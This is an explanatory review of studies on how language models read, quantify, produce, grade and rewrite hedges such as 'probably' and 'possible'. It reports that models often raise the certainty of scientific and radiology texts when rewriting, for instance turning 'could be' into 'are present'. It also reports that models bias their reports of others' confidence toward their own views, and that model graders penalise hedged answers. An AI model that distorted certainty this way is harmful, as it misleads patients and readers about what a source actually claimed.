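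Logically, negating a hypothesis should not make a classifier less confident about how it relates to the premise. If the premise is "The patient died on Monday" and the hypothesis is "The patient is alive", the correct label is "contradiction". If the hypothesis is changed to "The patient is not alive", the correct label becomes "entailment", and it is just as certain. Negating the hypothesis likewise changes entailment to contradiction, while neutral stays neutral.

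The paper reports accuracy against the original labels, which was 70.5% before the negation and 49.5% after it. Negation should have changed most of the labels, so a drop could mean that the model responded correctly. A perfect classifier would match the original labels only on the neutral pairs, which make up about a third of MNLI. If the sample had the same share of neutral pairs, BERT's 49.5% means that on at least 16% of the 200 pairs, or about 32, it gave the original label even though negation had made that label wrong. So the plain model was less sure of its answers and often failed to reverse them.

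Several differences between the two tests could explain why confidence fell in this one but not on "not excellent" and "not stable". UAT-LITE's confidence on the short inputs was so close to 100% that the gap between its label scores could have halved without changing the rounded figure. "It is not true that" is also more stilted than "not" next to an adjective, which is common in ordinary text, and it makes the hypothesis longer. The extra words may have caused some of the fall, and Hossain and colleagues didn't try "It is true that" as a control. People also find negation harder to process in sentences nobody would naturally say, so they might hesitate over some of these hypotheses too.

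Classifiers trained on MNLI also tend to learn a shortcut that links the word "not" to the "contradiction" label. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (2021) found that adding "not" to some hypotheses pushed RoBERTa, a BERT model with improved training, towards "contradiction" even when the correct answer was "entailment". In the example of the patient who died, the shortcut favours "contradiction" while the meaning of the sentences favours "entailment". A classifier that uses both will split its probability between the two labels, so its confidence will fall. This conflict wouldn't arise when classifying a single sentence by sentiment.

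### Medical questions with hedges

MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, is no better a test of hedges despite its size, because UAT-LITE and plain BERT both score close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Hossain and colleagues used simple word cues to pick out 751 questions that contain hedges and 723 that contain negation, with some questions in both groups. UAT-LITE answered 25.8% of the hedged questions and 26.1% of the negated ones correctly, compared with 23.4% and 24.8% for plain BERT.

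With a standard correction to its probabilities, UAT-LITE's calibration error on the hedged questions was 0.8 points, compared with 3.3 for plain BERT with the same correction. A low calibration error is easy to achieve when accuracy is at chance level, because the model only has to give every option about 25%. Neither model was ever 90% confident in an answer. The hedged and unhedged sets also contain different questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a hedge on confidence.

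### Other tests of classifiers

Larger experiments on BERT-type models give some idea of how these models handle hedges, but they examined the models' labels or predicted ratings rather than how confidence changes from one hedge to the next.

*PROPRES* (Asami and Sugawara, 2023) contains 12,000 sentence pairs, built to study what readers infer from a sentence. In 600 of them, the premise is a sentence such as "The doctor might shed tears again" and the hypothesis is the same sentence without the modal, "The doctor shed tears again." The right label is neutral, because the doctor may not have cried. A classifier that treats shared words as a sign of entailment would get the pair wrong, since the two sentences are nearly identical. Asami and Sugawara used these pairs as controls, along with similar ones built on negation, questions and conditionals. The best of the four models they tested,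 DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, did poorly on the controls as a group.

A test that checks only labels can miss a change in confidence. Suppose a classifier answered "entailment" for the "might" pair with 70% confidence, but would have answered with 99% confidence without the modal. The modal would have lowered its confidence, but someone using it to check a doctor's note would still get a label that treats a possibility as a fact.

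BERT-type models carry information about some kinds of uncertainty. In *Masked language models directly encode linguistic uncertainty*, Jacobs, Hubbard and Federmeier trained a probe (a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input) to tell whether the start of a sentence makes its last word easy to guess. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.43 with the share of people who guessed the word. However, this kind of uncertainty is about what comes next in a text, not whether a claim is true.

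Small models can also learn degrees of certainty when they are trained on them. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021), Pei and Jurgens fine-tuned SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, to predict how certain people judged scientific statements to be. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ratings, and RoBERTa did almost as well. To do well on this task, a model has to learn to tell a weak hedge from a strong one. A classifier trained only to separate positive reviews from negative ones may treat "probably" and "possibly" alike, because the difference seldom changes the label.

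## Do chat models give words such as "probably" the values people give them?

When asked what percentage "probably" stands for, current chat models give answers close to the human averages. They do worse at reporting how sure somebody else is, because the number they give shifts with how likely they themselves rate the claim, at least for models from 2024. They also hedge their own answers inconsistently, often using different hedges at much the same level of confidence.

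### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than today's chat models. The test used pairs of sentences for which people had already rated how probable the second was given the first. For example, people gave 100% to "A man takes a picture" after reading about a man in a white shirt taking a picture, so the correct version continued "It is certain that a man takes a picture." A wrong version used a phrase at least 40 points away, such as "unlikely", and the model had to give the correct version the higher score.

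GPT-2 scored 45.6% and RoBERTa 53.2%, where guessing would score 50%. Two language researchers scored 89.5% on a sample of 100 pairs. RoBERTa reached 84.4% after training on such pairs, so its size wasn't the obstacle. What it learned didn't carry over well between tasks, though. After training on problems that combine hedged facts, such as working out how likely it is that two things are both true, RoBERTa got 98% of those problems right but only 61% of the original pairs.

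Chat models did much better without special training. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the numbers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for 17 probability words in short contexts with people's answers in the University of Illinois survey. GPT-4's median matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but differed by 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely" and by 15 points for "likely". GPT-3.5's answers were closer to people's overall, although it is the weaker model on most other tasks.

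Tang and colleagues found statistically significant differences from people on 11 words for GPT-3.5 and 12 for GPT-4. The models were closer to people than those counts make them seem. For example, "probable" is one of GPT-3.5's 11 words, but the model's median for it was only five points from the human median, and most people answer in steps of five.

The language of the question mattered more for some phrases. GPT-3.5's median for "we doubt" differed by 65 points between English and Chinese, and GPT-4's by 40, probably because the common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which suggests that something is likely. The human answers came from an English survey, so they don't show how a Chinese reader would interpret the phrase.

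### Reporting somebody else's certainty

Asking for a number for a word on its own leaves out the speaker, whose certainty the word is supposed to express. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) instead used sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the claim is from Maria's perspective. The study combined 14 expressions with 60 statements that no reader could check. Ninety-four people in the United States answered 28 questions each, choosing from multiples of 5 between 0 and 100. Ten models received almost the same instructions, along with two solved examples, one for "impossible" and one for "certain".

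Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the percentage of people who had given the same one. If 30% of the human answers for "very likely" were 90, a model that answered 90 would score 30. Always choosing the most common human answer would score 27.6 on average. Google's Gemini Pro scored 25.4, GPT-4 scored 24.4 and GPT-4o scored 18.9, while individual people averaged 17.6. Seven of the ten models beat the average person. Of the three that didn't, the two smallest, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, also failed to give higher numbers to the more confident phrases.

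A model can score higher than people at matching human answers because the score rewards typical answers, and people often disagree with one another. The better models reproduced the human average but gave nearly the same number for a phrase each time. For GPT-4, GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3, the middle half of the answers covered a range up to 13 times narrower than for people. Drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one, widened the range for GPT-4o but hardly changed it for GPT-4.

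Belem and colleagues then replaced the uncheckable statements with 60 trivia statements, half of them true and half false. For example, one speaker might believe it likely that Mercury is the nearest planet to the sun, while another might believe it likely that Mars is. The question was still about the speaker's belief, so whether the statement was true should have made little difference to the answer. A new group of 89 people gave nearly the same answers in both cases, and their agreement with the earlier human answers fell by only 0.9 points. The models' agreement fell by 4.3 points on average.

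The models gave higher numbers when the statement was true than when it was false. For the six models that had matched people best, the difference averaged 7.0 points. The difference was 49.5 points for "possible" and about 6 for "uncertain". If these figures all cover the same six models, "possible" accounts for half of the overall difference, and the other 13 expressions average less than four points.

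Other results in the paper suggest a larger effect, so the direction of the shift is better established than its size. When the researchers used the models' full probabilities, the difference was 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). On 400 further statements from school science questions, it ranged from 5.9 to 17.3 points for nine of the ten models, with no reliable difference for Gemma 2B.

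Some of this shift may be defensible. "Possible" covers such a wide range that a reader has to guess where in it the speaker stands. Most speakers know that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, so someone who calls that "possible" may well be leaning towards yes. But people could reason the same way, and Belem and colleagues found a much smaller difference in people's answers. A shift of 50 points looks more like the model's own estimate of whether the claim is true.

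The same thing can happen when nobody asks for a number. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two short passages with the same structure, each saying that scientists believed something to be "probable". For the passage about human activity driving climate change, ChatGPT wrote a headline in which scientists "conclude" it. For the passage linking early vaccination to autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The weaker vaccine headline may be better for readers, but it no longer reports how sure the scientists in the passage were.

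So a model's reading of "possibly stable" in a doctor's note could depend on the model's own estimate of whether the patient is stable. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier. The largest later comparison left out speakers and statements, so it can't show whether newer models have the same problem.

### Eleven words and 19 models

That later comparison, by Petridis and colleagues from August 2026, covers 19 models, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open models such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers gave each model 11 words or phrases, one at a time, and asked for the probability "that the event described by the word" would happen. The prompt explained that 0 meant it definitely would not, 50 was a coin flip and 100 meant it definitely would. They asked each question ten times.

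On average, the models put the words in the same order as people. They also agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference from the human figures was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

The size of that difference depends on which human average one uses. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people's interpretations and uses of the word ranged from 17% to 89%. People commonly read it as either "it could go either way" or "we can't rule it out", and the models' average is close to the first reading and far from the second. The prompt may have contributed to this by describing the middle of the scale as a coin flip. Petridis and colleagues used only one wording of their instructions, so they couldn't check whether it did.

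The values that models give to opposite words add up to nearly 100 more often than the values people give. "Likely" and "unlikely" add up to 95.7 for the models and 85 in the human figures from Mosteller and Youtz. "Probable" and "improbable" add up to 91.3 for the models and 84 for people. This makes the models a little less like the people in those studies, but it doesn't make them more logical, because such pairs don't have to add up to 100.

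The human figures come from studies published in 1990 or earlier, and the age of those studies may explain part of the difference. The models' sums are only about four and six points higher than those in Kucharski's recent quiz, or two or three points per word.

Petridis and colleagues found that the models gave higher numbers than people to both positive and negative words. Their abstract describes "a systematic upward bias for negative expressions", but their detailed results don't support singling out negative words. The excess was 2.1 points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable" (p = 0.05), and the median difference was only 0.9 points. The difference was no longer significant when the models also had to explain their answers. In the body of the paper, the researchers reasonably call the asymmetry suggestive rather than established.

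When asked to explain their answers, most models became more consistent from one attempt to the next, but they agreed less with one another, and their answers stayed above the human ones. Some answers were badly wrong. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes put "impossible" at 50% or 90%. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, once put "almost certain" at 1% because it estimated how likely someone was to type the prompt.

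Several larger models gave more varied values for "possible" when they had to explain their answers, though their values for other words hardly varied. People read "possible" in two ways, and perhaps writing out a reason led the models to different readings on different attempts. Petridis and colleagues had only ten answers per model and didn't test whether the answers fell into two groups.

### Certainty in Korean grammar

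Words such as "likely" translate readily into percentages, but many languages also express certainty through grammar. In *Assessing GPT models' Sensitivity to Epistemic Meanings in Korean Periphrastic Construction*, Lee, Kang and Song tested GPT-4.1 on Korean sentences such as "I wonder whether Minci will come to school tomorrow." Korean has four endings that correspond to "whether", two of which signal weaker commitment than the others. The researchers combined these endings with verbs such as "wonder", "not know" and "seem", added sentences with "doubt" and "think", and wrote 100 sentences for each of 16 combinations.

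When GPT-4.1 had to choose between 10%, 50% and 90% for a sentence shown by itself, it chose 50% almost every time. That answer is sensible for "wonder" and "do not know", but much less so for "doubt", where it chose 50% in 89 of 100 sentences and 90% in nine more, or for "think", where it chose 50% in 88.

In another task, GPT-4.1 read a description of how likely a character thought an event was, then judged whether a sentence with a verb such as "doubt" or "think" fitted that view. It accepted "doubt" in 99 of 100 cases when the character thought the event very unlikely, and in none of the others. It accepted "think" in 90 cases when the character thought the event very likely, and almost never otherwise. GPT-4.1's answers in this task therefore reflected some of what these verbs convey, but the percentages it chose for sentences by themselves did not.

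Lee and colleagues credit the added context, but the task had changed too. The model now only had to check a sentence against a view stated in the prompt, rather than place it on a scale. The human answers came from an earlier yes-or-no experiment, so there is no human result to compare with the preference for 50%.

Even with context, GPT-4.1 missed distinctions that Korean speakers made. Their judgements changed with the ending as well as the verb, while the model treated the endings much alike. For "worried", people mostly chose the 10% reading, but the model accepted each level in only 10 to 22 of 100 cases, and its responses often treated the verb as describing an emotion rather than a degree of certainty. The main exception was "seem" with one of the weaker endings, a common combination, where the model's answers were close to people's.

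### From a number to a word and back

A model that hedges its own answer has to do the reverse and turn a level of confidence into a word. Petridis and colleagues tested a simple version of this by giving each model a random number between 0 and 100 and asking for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its phrase and asked for a number. The error is the difference between the two numbers.

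| Model | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

A model that ignored the phrase and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. The last two did worse than that, as did Mistral 7B, whose final numbers had no reliable connection with the original ones.

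Some error is unavoidable, because a model has a limited number of phrases. If its phrases stand for k different numbers, the best spacing puts each number in the middle of a band 100/k points wide. A random number then lies on average a quarter of a band's width from the middle of its band, so the smallest possible average error is 25/k points. GPT-5.5 ended up with 15 different numbers, which gives a minimum of 1.7 points. The other 2.8 points of its average error come from inconsistency or from phrases that aren't evenly spaced.

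The best models therefore have words for many levels of probability and interpret them much as they use them. But in this test the prompt gave the probability. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the harder task of working out the probability first. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of which were below 99, and asked whether the next one would "almost certainly", "likely" or "maybe" be below 99, or whether that was unlikely. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four measures of consistency but was far from perfect on most. It often chose the same phrase throughout a series of questions in which the probability kept rising.

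### How sure is a model when it writes "probably"?

When a model answers an ordinary question, it isn't given a number or data set to base its hedges on. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined whether models still use each hedge at a consistent level of confidence, even if that level differs from the human one. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, people who used it often could learn what it meant.

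They asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one epistemic marker per sentence when unsure. To measure the confidence behind a sentence, they asked the same question again several times and counted how many of the K new answers contradicted it:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / K)

If two of ten new answers contradict the sentence, the model's confidence in it is 80%. This measures how consistently the model answers, so a model that always makes the same mistake counts as confident. Liu and Cohan then averaged the confidence of all sentences containing a given marker and called the result its marker internal confidence. If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 90%, 60% and 60%, the value for "I think" would be 70%. They also calculated a value for sentences without a hedge, treating the absence of a hedge as a marker.

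The researchers used seven measures to check how stable and how distinct these values were.

| What it measures | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Average error when a marker's value predicts confidence on new questions from the same dataset | 8–16 points |
| The same error on questions from a different dataset | 12–29 points |
| How much a marker's value varies between datasets (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.11–0.40 |
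| How much the markers' values differ within a dataset (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.08–0.29 |
| How well the order of the markers agrees between datasets (correlation) | 0.32–0.90 |
| Whether markers have higher values on datasets where the model is more accurate (correlation) | 0.07–0.70 |
| Whether markers have higher values on datasets where the model's hedges, as people would read them, fit its confidence better (correlation) | −0.66–0.68 |

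The values are fairly accurate for new questions of the same kind from the same dataset, where the median model's error is 11 points. On a different dataset, the error rises to 21 points, which is nearly as large as the 25-point difference between the human medians for "likely" and "possible".

Part of the reason is that a marker's value depends on how hard the questions are. In most of the models, the same marker corresponded to lower confidence on datasets where the model made more mistakes. Someone who learned how far to trust a model's "perhaps" from its answers to easy questions would therefore trust it too much on hard ones.

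A model can have small errors on this test even if its choice of hedge conveys nothing. This would happen if it were 90% sure whenever it hedged, whatever word it used. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors within a dataset and were among the three best across datasets, but they also distinguished least between markers. Their variation was only 0.08, which would be a standard deviation of about seven points if their markers had an average value of 90%.

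The order of the markers was more stable across datasets, but for some models this depended largely on including sentences without a hedge, which models are usually surest of. With those sentences included, the correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. When Liu and Cohan removed them, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models.

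Most of these models are consistent about whether to hedge but much less consistent about which hedge to use. This is better evidence for a difference between coarse and graded cues than the 15 inputs in the *UAT-LITE* experiment, though it concerns the words models write rather than those they read. The models still didn't use hedges at random. In the larger models, the markers' values tended to form several groups at different levels of confidence, but the groups were close together.

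Liu and Cohan's results suggest that the level of confidence at which models write a word such as "unlikely" varies with the kind of question, by more than the few points that separate models from people. This also weakens a warning from Petridis and colleagues that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will take the risk to be lower than the model's estimate, because models assign higher numbers than people to such words. Their conclusion would follow if models wrote "unlikely" at the same level of confidence that they state for the word when asked.

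The markers became even harder to tell apart when the prompt told the models that they are good at judging their own uncertainty. Their variation fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier research had found that such a prompt brings models' hedging closer to what people expect.

### Training a model to hedge

Training works better. Eikema and colleagues had a model answer 5,654 factual questions from the PopQA dataset ten times each. For each answer, they measured what share of the other answers did not contradict it, and added a hedge to match. For example, they used "possible" for a share between 40% and 55%, "certain" for one above 90%, and "impossible" for one at 10% or below. They then trained the model on the hedged answers.

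Eikema and colleagues aimed to change how the model expresses its confidence without changing the confidence itself. Other researchers, including Arslan Chaudhry and colleagues in 2024, had trained models to match their hedges to the chance of being right, which requires knowing which answers are correct. Eikema and colleagues needed only the questions and the model, plus some help from other models to word and compare answers. The drawback is that a model that is consistently wrong will learn to sound certain about its mistakes.

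They scored each answer by comparing how sure it sounded with how sure the model was. An answer that sounds 70% certain when the model's confidence is 40% is off by 0.3 and scores 0.7. They averaged the scores within bands of confidence and then across the bands, so that a model couldn't do well by matching its confidence only on easy questions. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

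Before training, the three models, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, scored 0.52 or 0.53. Prompting them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59. After training on answers with the hedge within the sentence, they scored between 0.71 and 0.79. Adding the hedge as a separate sentence, such as "It is likely", worked less well, with scores between 0.59 and 0.73.

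The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions that were not used in training, on which the largest model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points across the three sets. All three sets call for short factual answers, and the method has not been tested on longer texts.

The model could also learn a different scale. When the researchers replaced their phrases with others, such as "maybe" and "good chance", the score was 0.80, slightly higher than before. GPT-5 judged how sure each answer sounded, using examples from the scale the model had learned. The scores therefore show that a model can learn to apply a given scale to its own confidence, but the researchers did not test whether people would read the answers the same way.

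Some of the answers would surprise people. PopQA is hard, and the largest model often had low confidence, so about a third of its answers to the test questions used "impossible" and another fifth used "almost impossible". When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the model answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. The hedge may accurately reflect the model's confidence, but a person with so little confidence in an answer would call it a guess or say that they didn't know.

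## What happens to a hedge when a model answers, judges or rewrites a text?

Hedges affect the results when people ask a chat model questions, have it grade answers or tell it to rewrite a report. Some models mark correct answers as wrong when the answers contain a hedge, which people rarely do. When models rewrite scientific findings or radiology reports, they often change how certain the text sounds, and most models raise the certainty more often than they lower it.

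### Answering after "I think" or "I'm certain"

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) added 50 epistemic markers to trivia questions, one at a time, and had models complete prompts such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's". Three of the four question sets had 200 questions each, and the fourth had 53 about capital cities.

GPT-3's accuracy on the same questions varied by more than 80 percentage points depending on the marker. On questions about capital cities, it got 14% right after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other markers. Across the four sets of questions, it averaged 47% after hedges and 40% after expressions of certainty. Most of that difference came from verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true.

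Adding a hedge to a question generally didn't make the answers more accurate. On one set of questions, GPT-3 got 63% right with no marker, 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 42% after "I'm certain it's". A few markers raised accuracy, such as "Online says it's", at 66%.

Hedges made GPT-3 slightly less confident than expressions of certainty did, as one would expect, but it was right more often after hedges. On the same set, its correct answers had an average probability of 53% after hedges and 55% after expressions of certainty. It also spread the remaining probability more evenly over other answers after a hedge.

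Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a large collection of training text, by counting phrases in its posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were more common in answers, at 436 times per million words compared with 222 in questions. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people giving help often soften their advice to be polite. A model that has learned this pattern may treat an expression of certainty as a sign that the writer doesn't know the answer.

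This account is plausible, but the counts don't prove it. Verbs like "realize" caused most of the loss, and neither "I'm sure" nor "It must be" contains one. The researchers also didn't train a model on text with a different pattern to see whether the effect disappeared.

They found something similar with percentages. When the prompt stated a confidence level, such as "I'm 90% sure it's", accuracy usually peaked at stated levels between 70% and 90% and fell at 0% and 100%. The researchers suggest that people seldom use "100%" to express certainty. In a sample of 100 uses from Stack Exchange, 22 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

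The difference between hedges and expressions of certainty was smaller for GPT-4, which got 82.2% right after hedges and 79.3% after expressions of certainty. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) attached the hedge to a false claim instead. They gave models statements such as "The capital of France might be London", then asked whether London was the capital and whether Paris was. They phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and counted how often a model abandoned an answer it had previously got right.

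Du and colleagues found that, across 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, claims with "might" and similar hedges were less persuasive than most other phrasings. Readers should treat hedges the same way, since a speaker who is unsure gives them less reason to change their minds. Reports of somebody else's belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London," were also less persuasive than most phrasings, while commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were more persuasive than most. The study grouped all hedges together, so its results don't show whether "probably" persuades a model more than "possibly".

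### "I believe that" before a false claim

If someone says "I believe that p" and then asks "Do I believe that p?", a model should answer "yes", even if p is false. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on false beliefs. The models confirmed that the speaker held the belief 54.4% of the time, and that another person held it 80.7% of the time.

Their later journal article covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. For third-person beliefs, such as "Mary believes that...", their accuracy was only 1.6% lower when the belief was false. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand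 truth and belief* that the newer models were right about 95% of false third-person beliefs and 62.6% of false first-person ones.

The third-person results show that these models can usually distinguish what someone believes from what is true. The first-person question is also odd, because the user has just given the answer. A model may take it as a request to check the claim, as a person might.

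Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open models. They used 500 true and 500 false claims and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of responses checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for responses that didn't check.

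The researchers then told the models to answer the question about the user's stated belief and not to check facts. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", this raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%. An instruction that mentioned the user's belief but left fact-checking optional raised it only to 56.8%, so most of the improvement came from telling the models not to check facts.

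Newer models weren't always better. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs introduced by "I believe", while the more recent Qwen 3.5 35B confirmed only 33%. The instruction raised Qwen's figure to 96%.

The wording affected accuracy, but the effect didn't follow the degree of certainty expressed. On average, the models were about 50 points less accurate on false claims than on true ones after both "I vaguely remember" and "I am certain". For "believe", the difference was 28 points. After "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims than on true ones, perhaps because rejecting a false claim then means agreeing with the user.

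Stated confidence had little effect until it reached 100%. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate at every level from 0% to 80%. At 100%, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while their accuracy on true claims changed by less than five points. A user who claims complete certainty about something false may be more likely to prompt a correction, but Nguyen and Salim didn't test that explanation.

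### Grading hedged answers

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers because it is cheaper than paying people. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges change the grades. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions and made versions with a hedge, with a strengthener and with neither. The grader was given the question, a reference answer and one version, and judged whether that version was correct. A hedge doesn't change whether the answer matches the reference, so the grade should stay the same.

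The table shows how often each grader accepted correct answers written by GPT-4.

| Grader | No marker | Strengthener | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Llama 3 8B rejected about half the correct answers when they contained a hedge, and GPT-4o rejected about a quarter. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more correct answers with a hedge than without one. The graders that marked down hedged answers also caught more wrong answers, because a hedge made them more likely to reject any answer. Llama 3 8B caught 87.2% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were hedged, up from 46.8% when they were not.

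People hardly reacted to the hedges. Nine annotators judged answers to 100 of the questions, three for each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain answers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with hedges. These figures combine correct and wrong answers, so they could partly hide a tendency to reject hedged answers, which would lower accuracy on correct answers but raise it on wrong ones. But GPT-4o's combined accuracy on the full set still fell from 89.6% to 79.7%, and an effect of that size would probably have shown up in the human results.

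Hedges can also change which of two models appears better. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, that fell to 22.8%. A developer who used such a grader to choose or train models would therefore favour models that leave out hedges, even accurate ones. All five graders date from 2023 or 2024, and GPT-4 Turbo's results show that the bias wasn't universal even then.

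### Hedges in political discussion

People also use hedges to judge the tone of a discussion. *How Humans and LLMs Differ in Processing Uncertainty in Polarized Discourse* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2026) compared how 122 people and several models rated the same AI-generated social media posts about universal basic income. They rated uncertainty, emotion, the prominence of group identity and how polarised the discussion seemed. To make the comparison closer, the researchers gave the models personas that copied individual participants' rating habits.

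Both people and models distinguished polarised discussions from moderate ones, but the models exaggerated the differences, by more than sixfold in the most extreme cases. When people perceived more uncertainty in the posts, they perceived less polarisation, even when the posts varied in emotion. The models' ratings showed no such link. The models seem to have detected the uncertainty without using it to interpret the rest of the discussion.

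Donkers and Ziegler describe this as a difference in how people and models process the posts. Their evidence is a statistical analysis of how the ratings relate to one another, which provides little information about what happens inside a model. The analysis also covers only one political topic.

### How researchers measure certainty distortion

A model that rewrites a text can remove a hedge without changing the topic or adding any new facts. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call a change in how certain a text sounds "certainty distortion". For a single rewrite, they define the change as

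δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

where c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't 0.

The researchers use GPT-5.4 mini to compare the certainty of the two texts, rather than calculating c for each one. The model isn't told which text is the original, and it rates which sounds more certain on a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle. It rates each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two ratings point in opposite directions, the researchers count the pair as unchanged.

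To check this method, 129 people compared 240 pairs of texts. The model's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, while an individual person's ratings correlated with those of the others at 0.34 on average. The method is therefore at least as good as asking one person, but people agree only weakly about small differences in certainty.

### Science, news and radiology

Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers, first as a paraphrase and then as if for *The New York Times*. They also rewrote 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, both as a paraphrase and in plain language for patients. The researchers had chosen half of the X-ray sentences because they sounded uncertain. The table shows the share of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the original.

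| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of these changes were slight. If only clear differences count, the models' rates for news fall to between 4.3% and 15.6%. News articles that people wrote about the same findings had a distortion rate of 23.9% on the original measure, well below the models' rates. The comparison is rough because the journalists had different instructions and may have had more information.

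Claude, Gemini and Qwen made texts more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it in radiology texts, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. Both models raised and lowered certainty about equally often in science texts.

In news rewriting, larger models still changed the certainty of many sentences: 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 46.1% for GPT-5.4. Models often overstate findings, but GPT-5.4 raised the certainty of only 15.1% of the sentences, so it lowered the certainty of 31%.

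A model's own view of a claim doesn't seem to explain the changes. Belem and colleagues found almost no relationship between whether a model agreed with a scientific claim and whether its rewrite made the claim sound more certain. By contrast, when models report how sure somebody else is, they tend to give a higher number if the statement is true.

### How a possibility becomes a fact

The researchers also had each model rewrite its own output until it had five versions, and compared each version with the original. Most of the change in the science texts happened in the first rewrite, while the radiology texts kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. The share of sentences that became less certain hardly changed for any model.

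One radiology report contained the sentence "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around the lungs). A rewrite changed "could be" to "may be present", and a later one changed that to "are present". People give "could" and "may" nearly the same probability, so the first change loses almost nothing, but the second states a possibility as a fact. The next rewrite starts from "are present", so the model cannot tell from the text that the radiologist was unsure.

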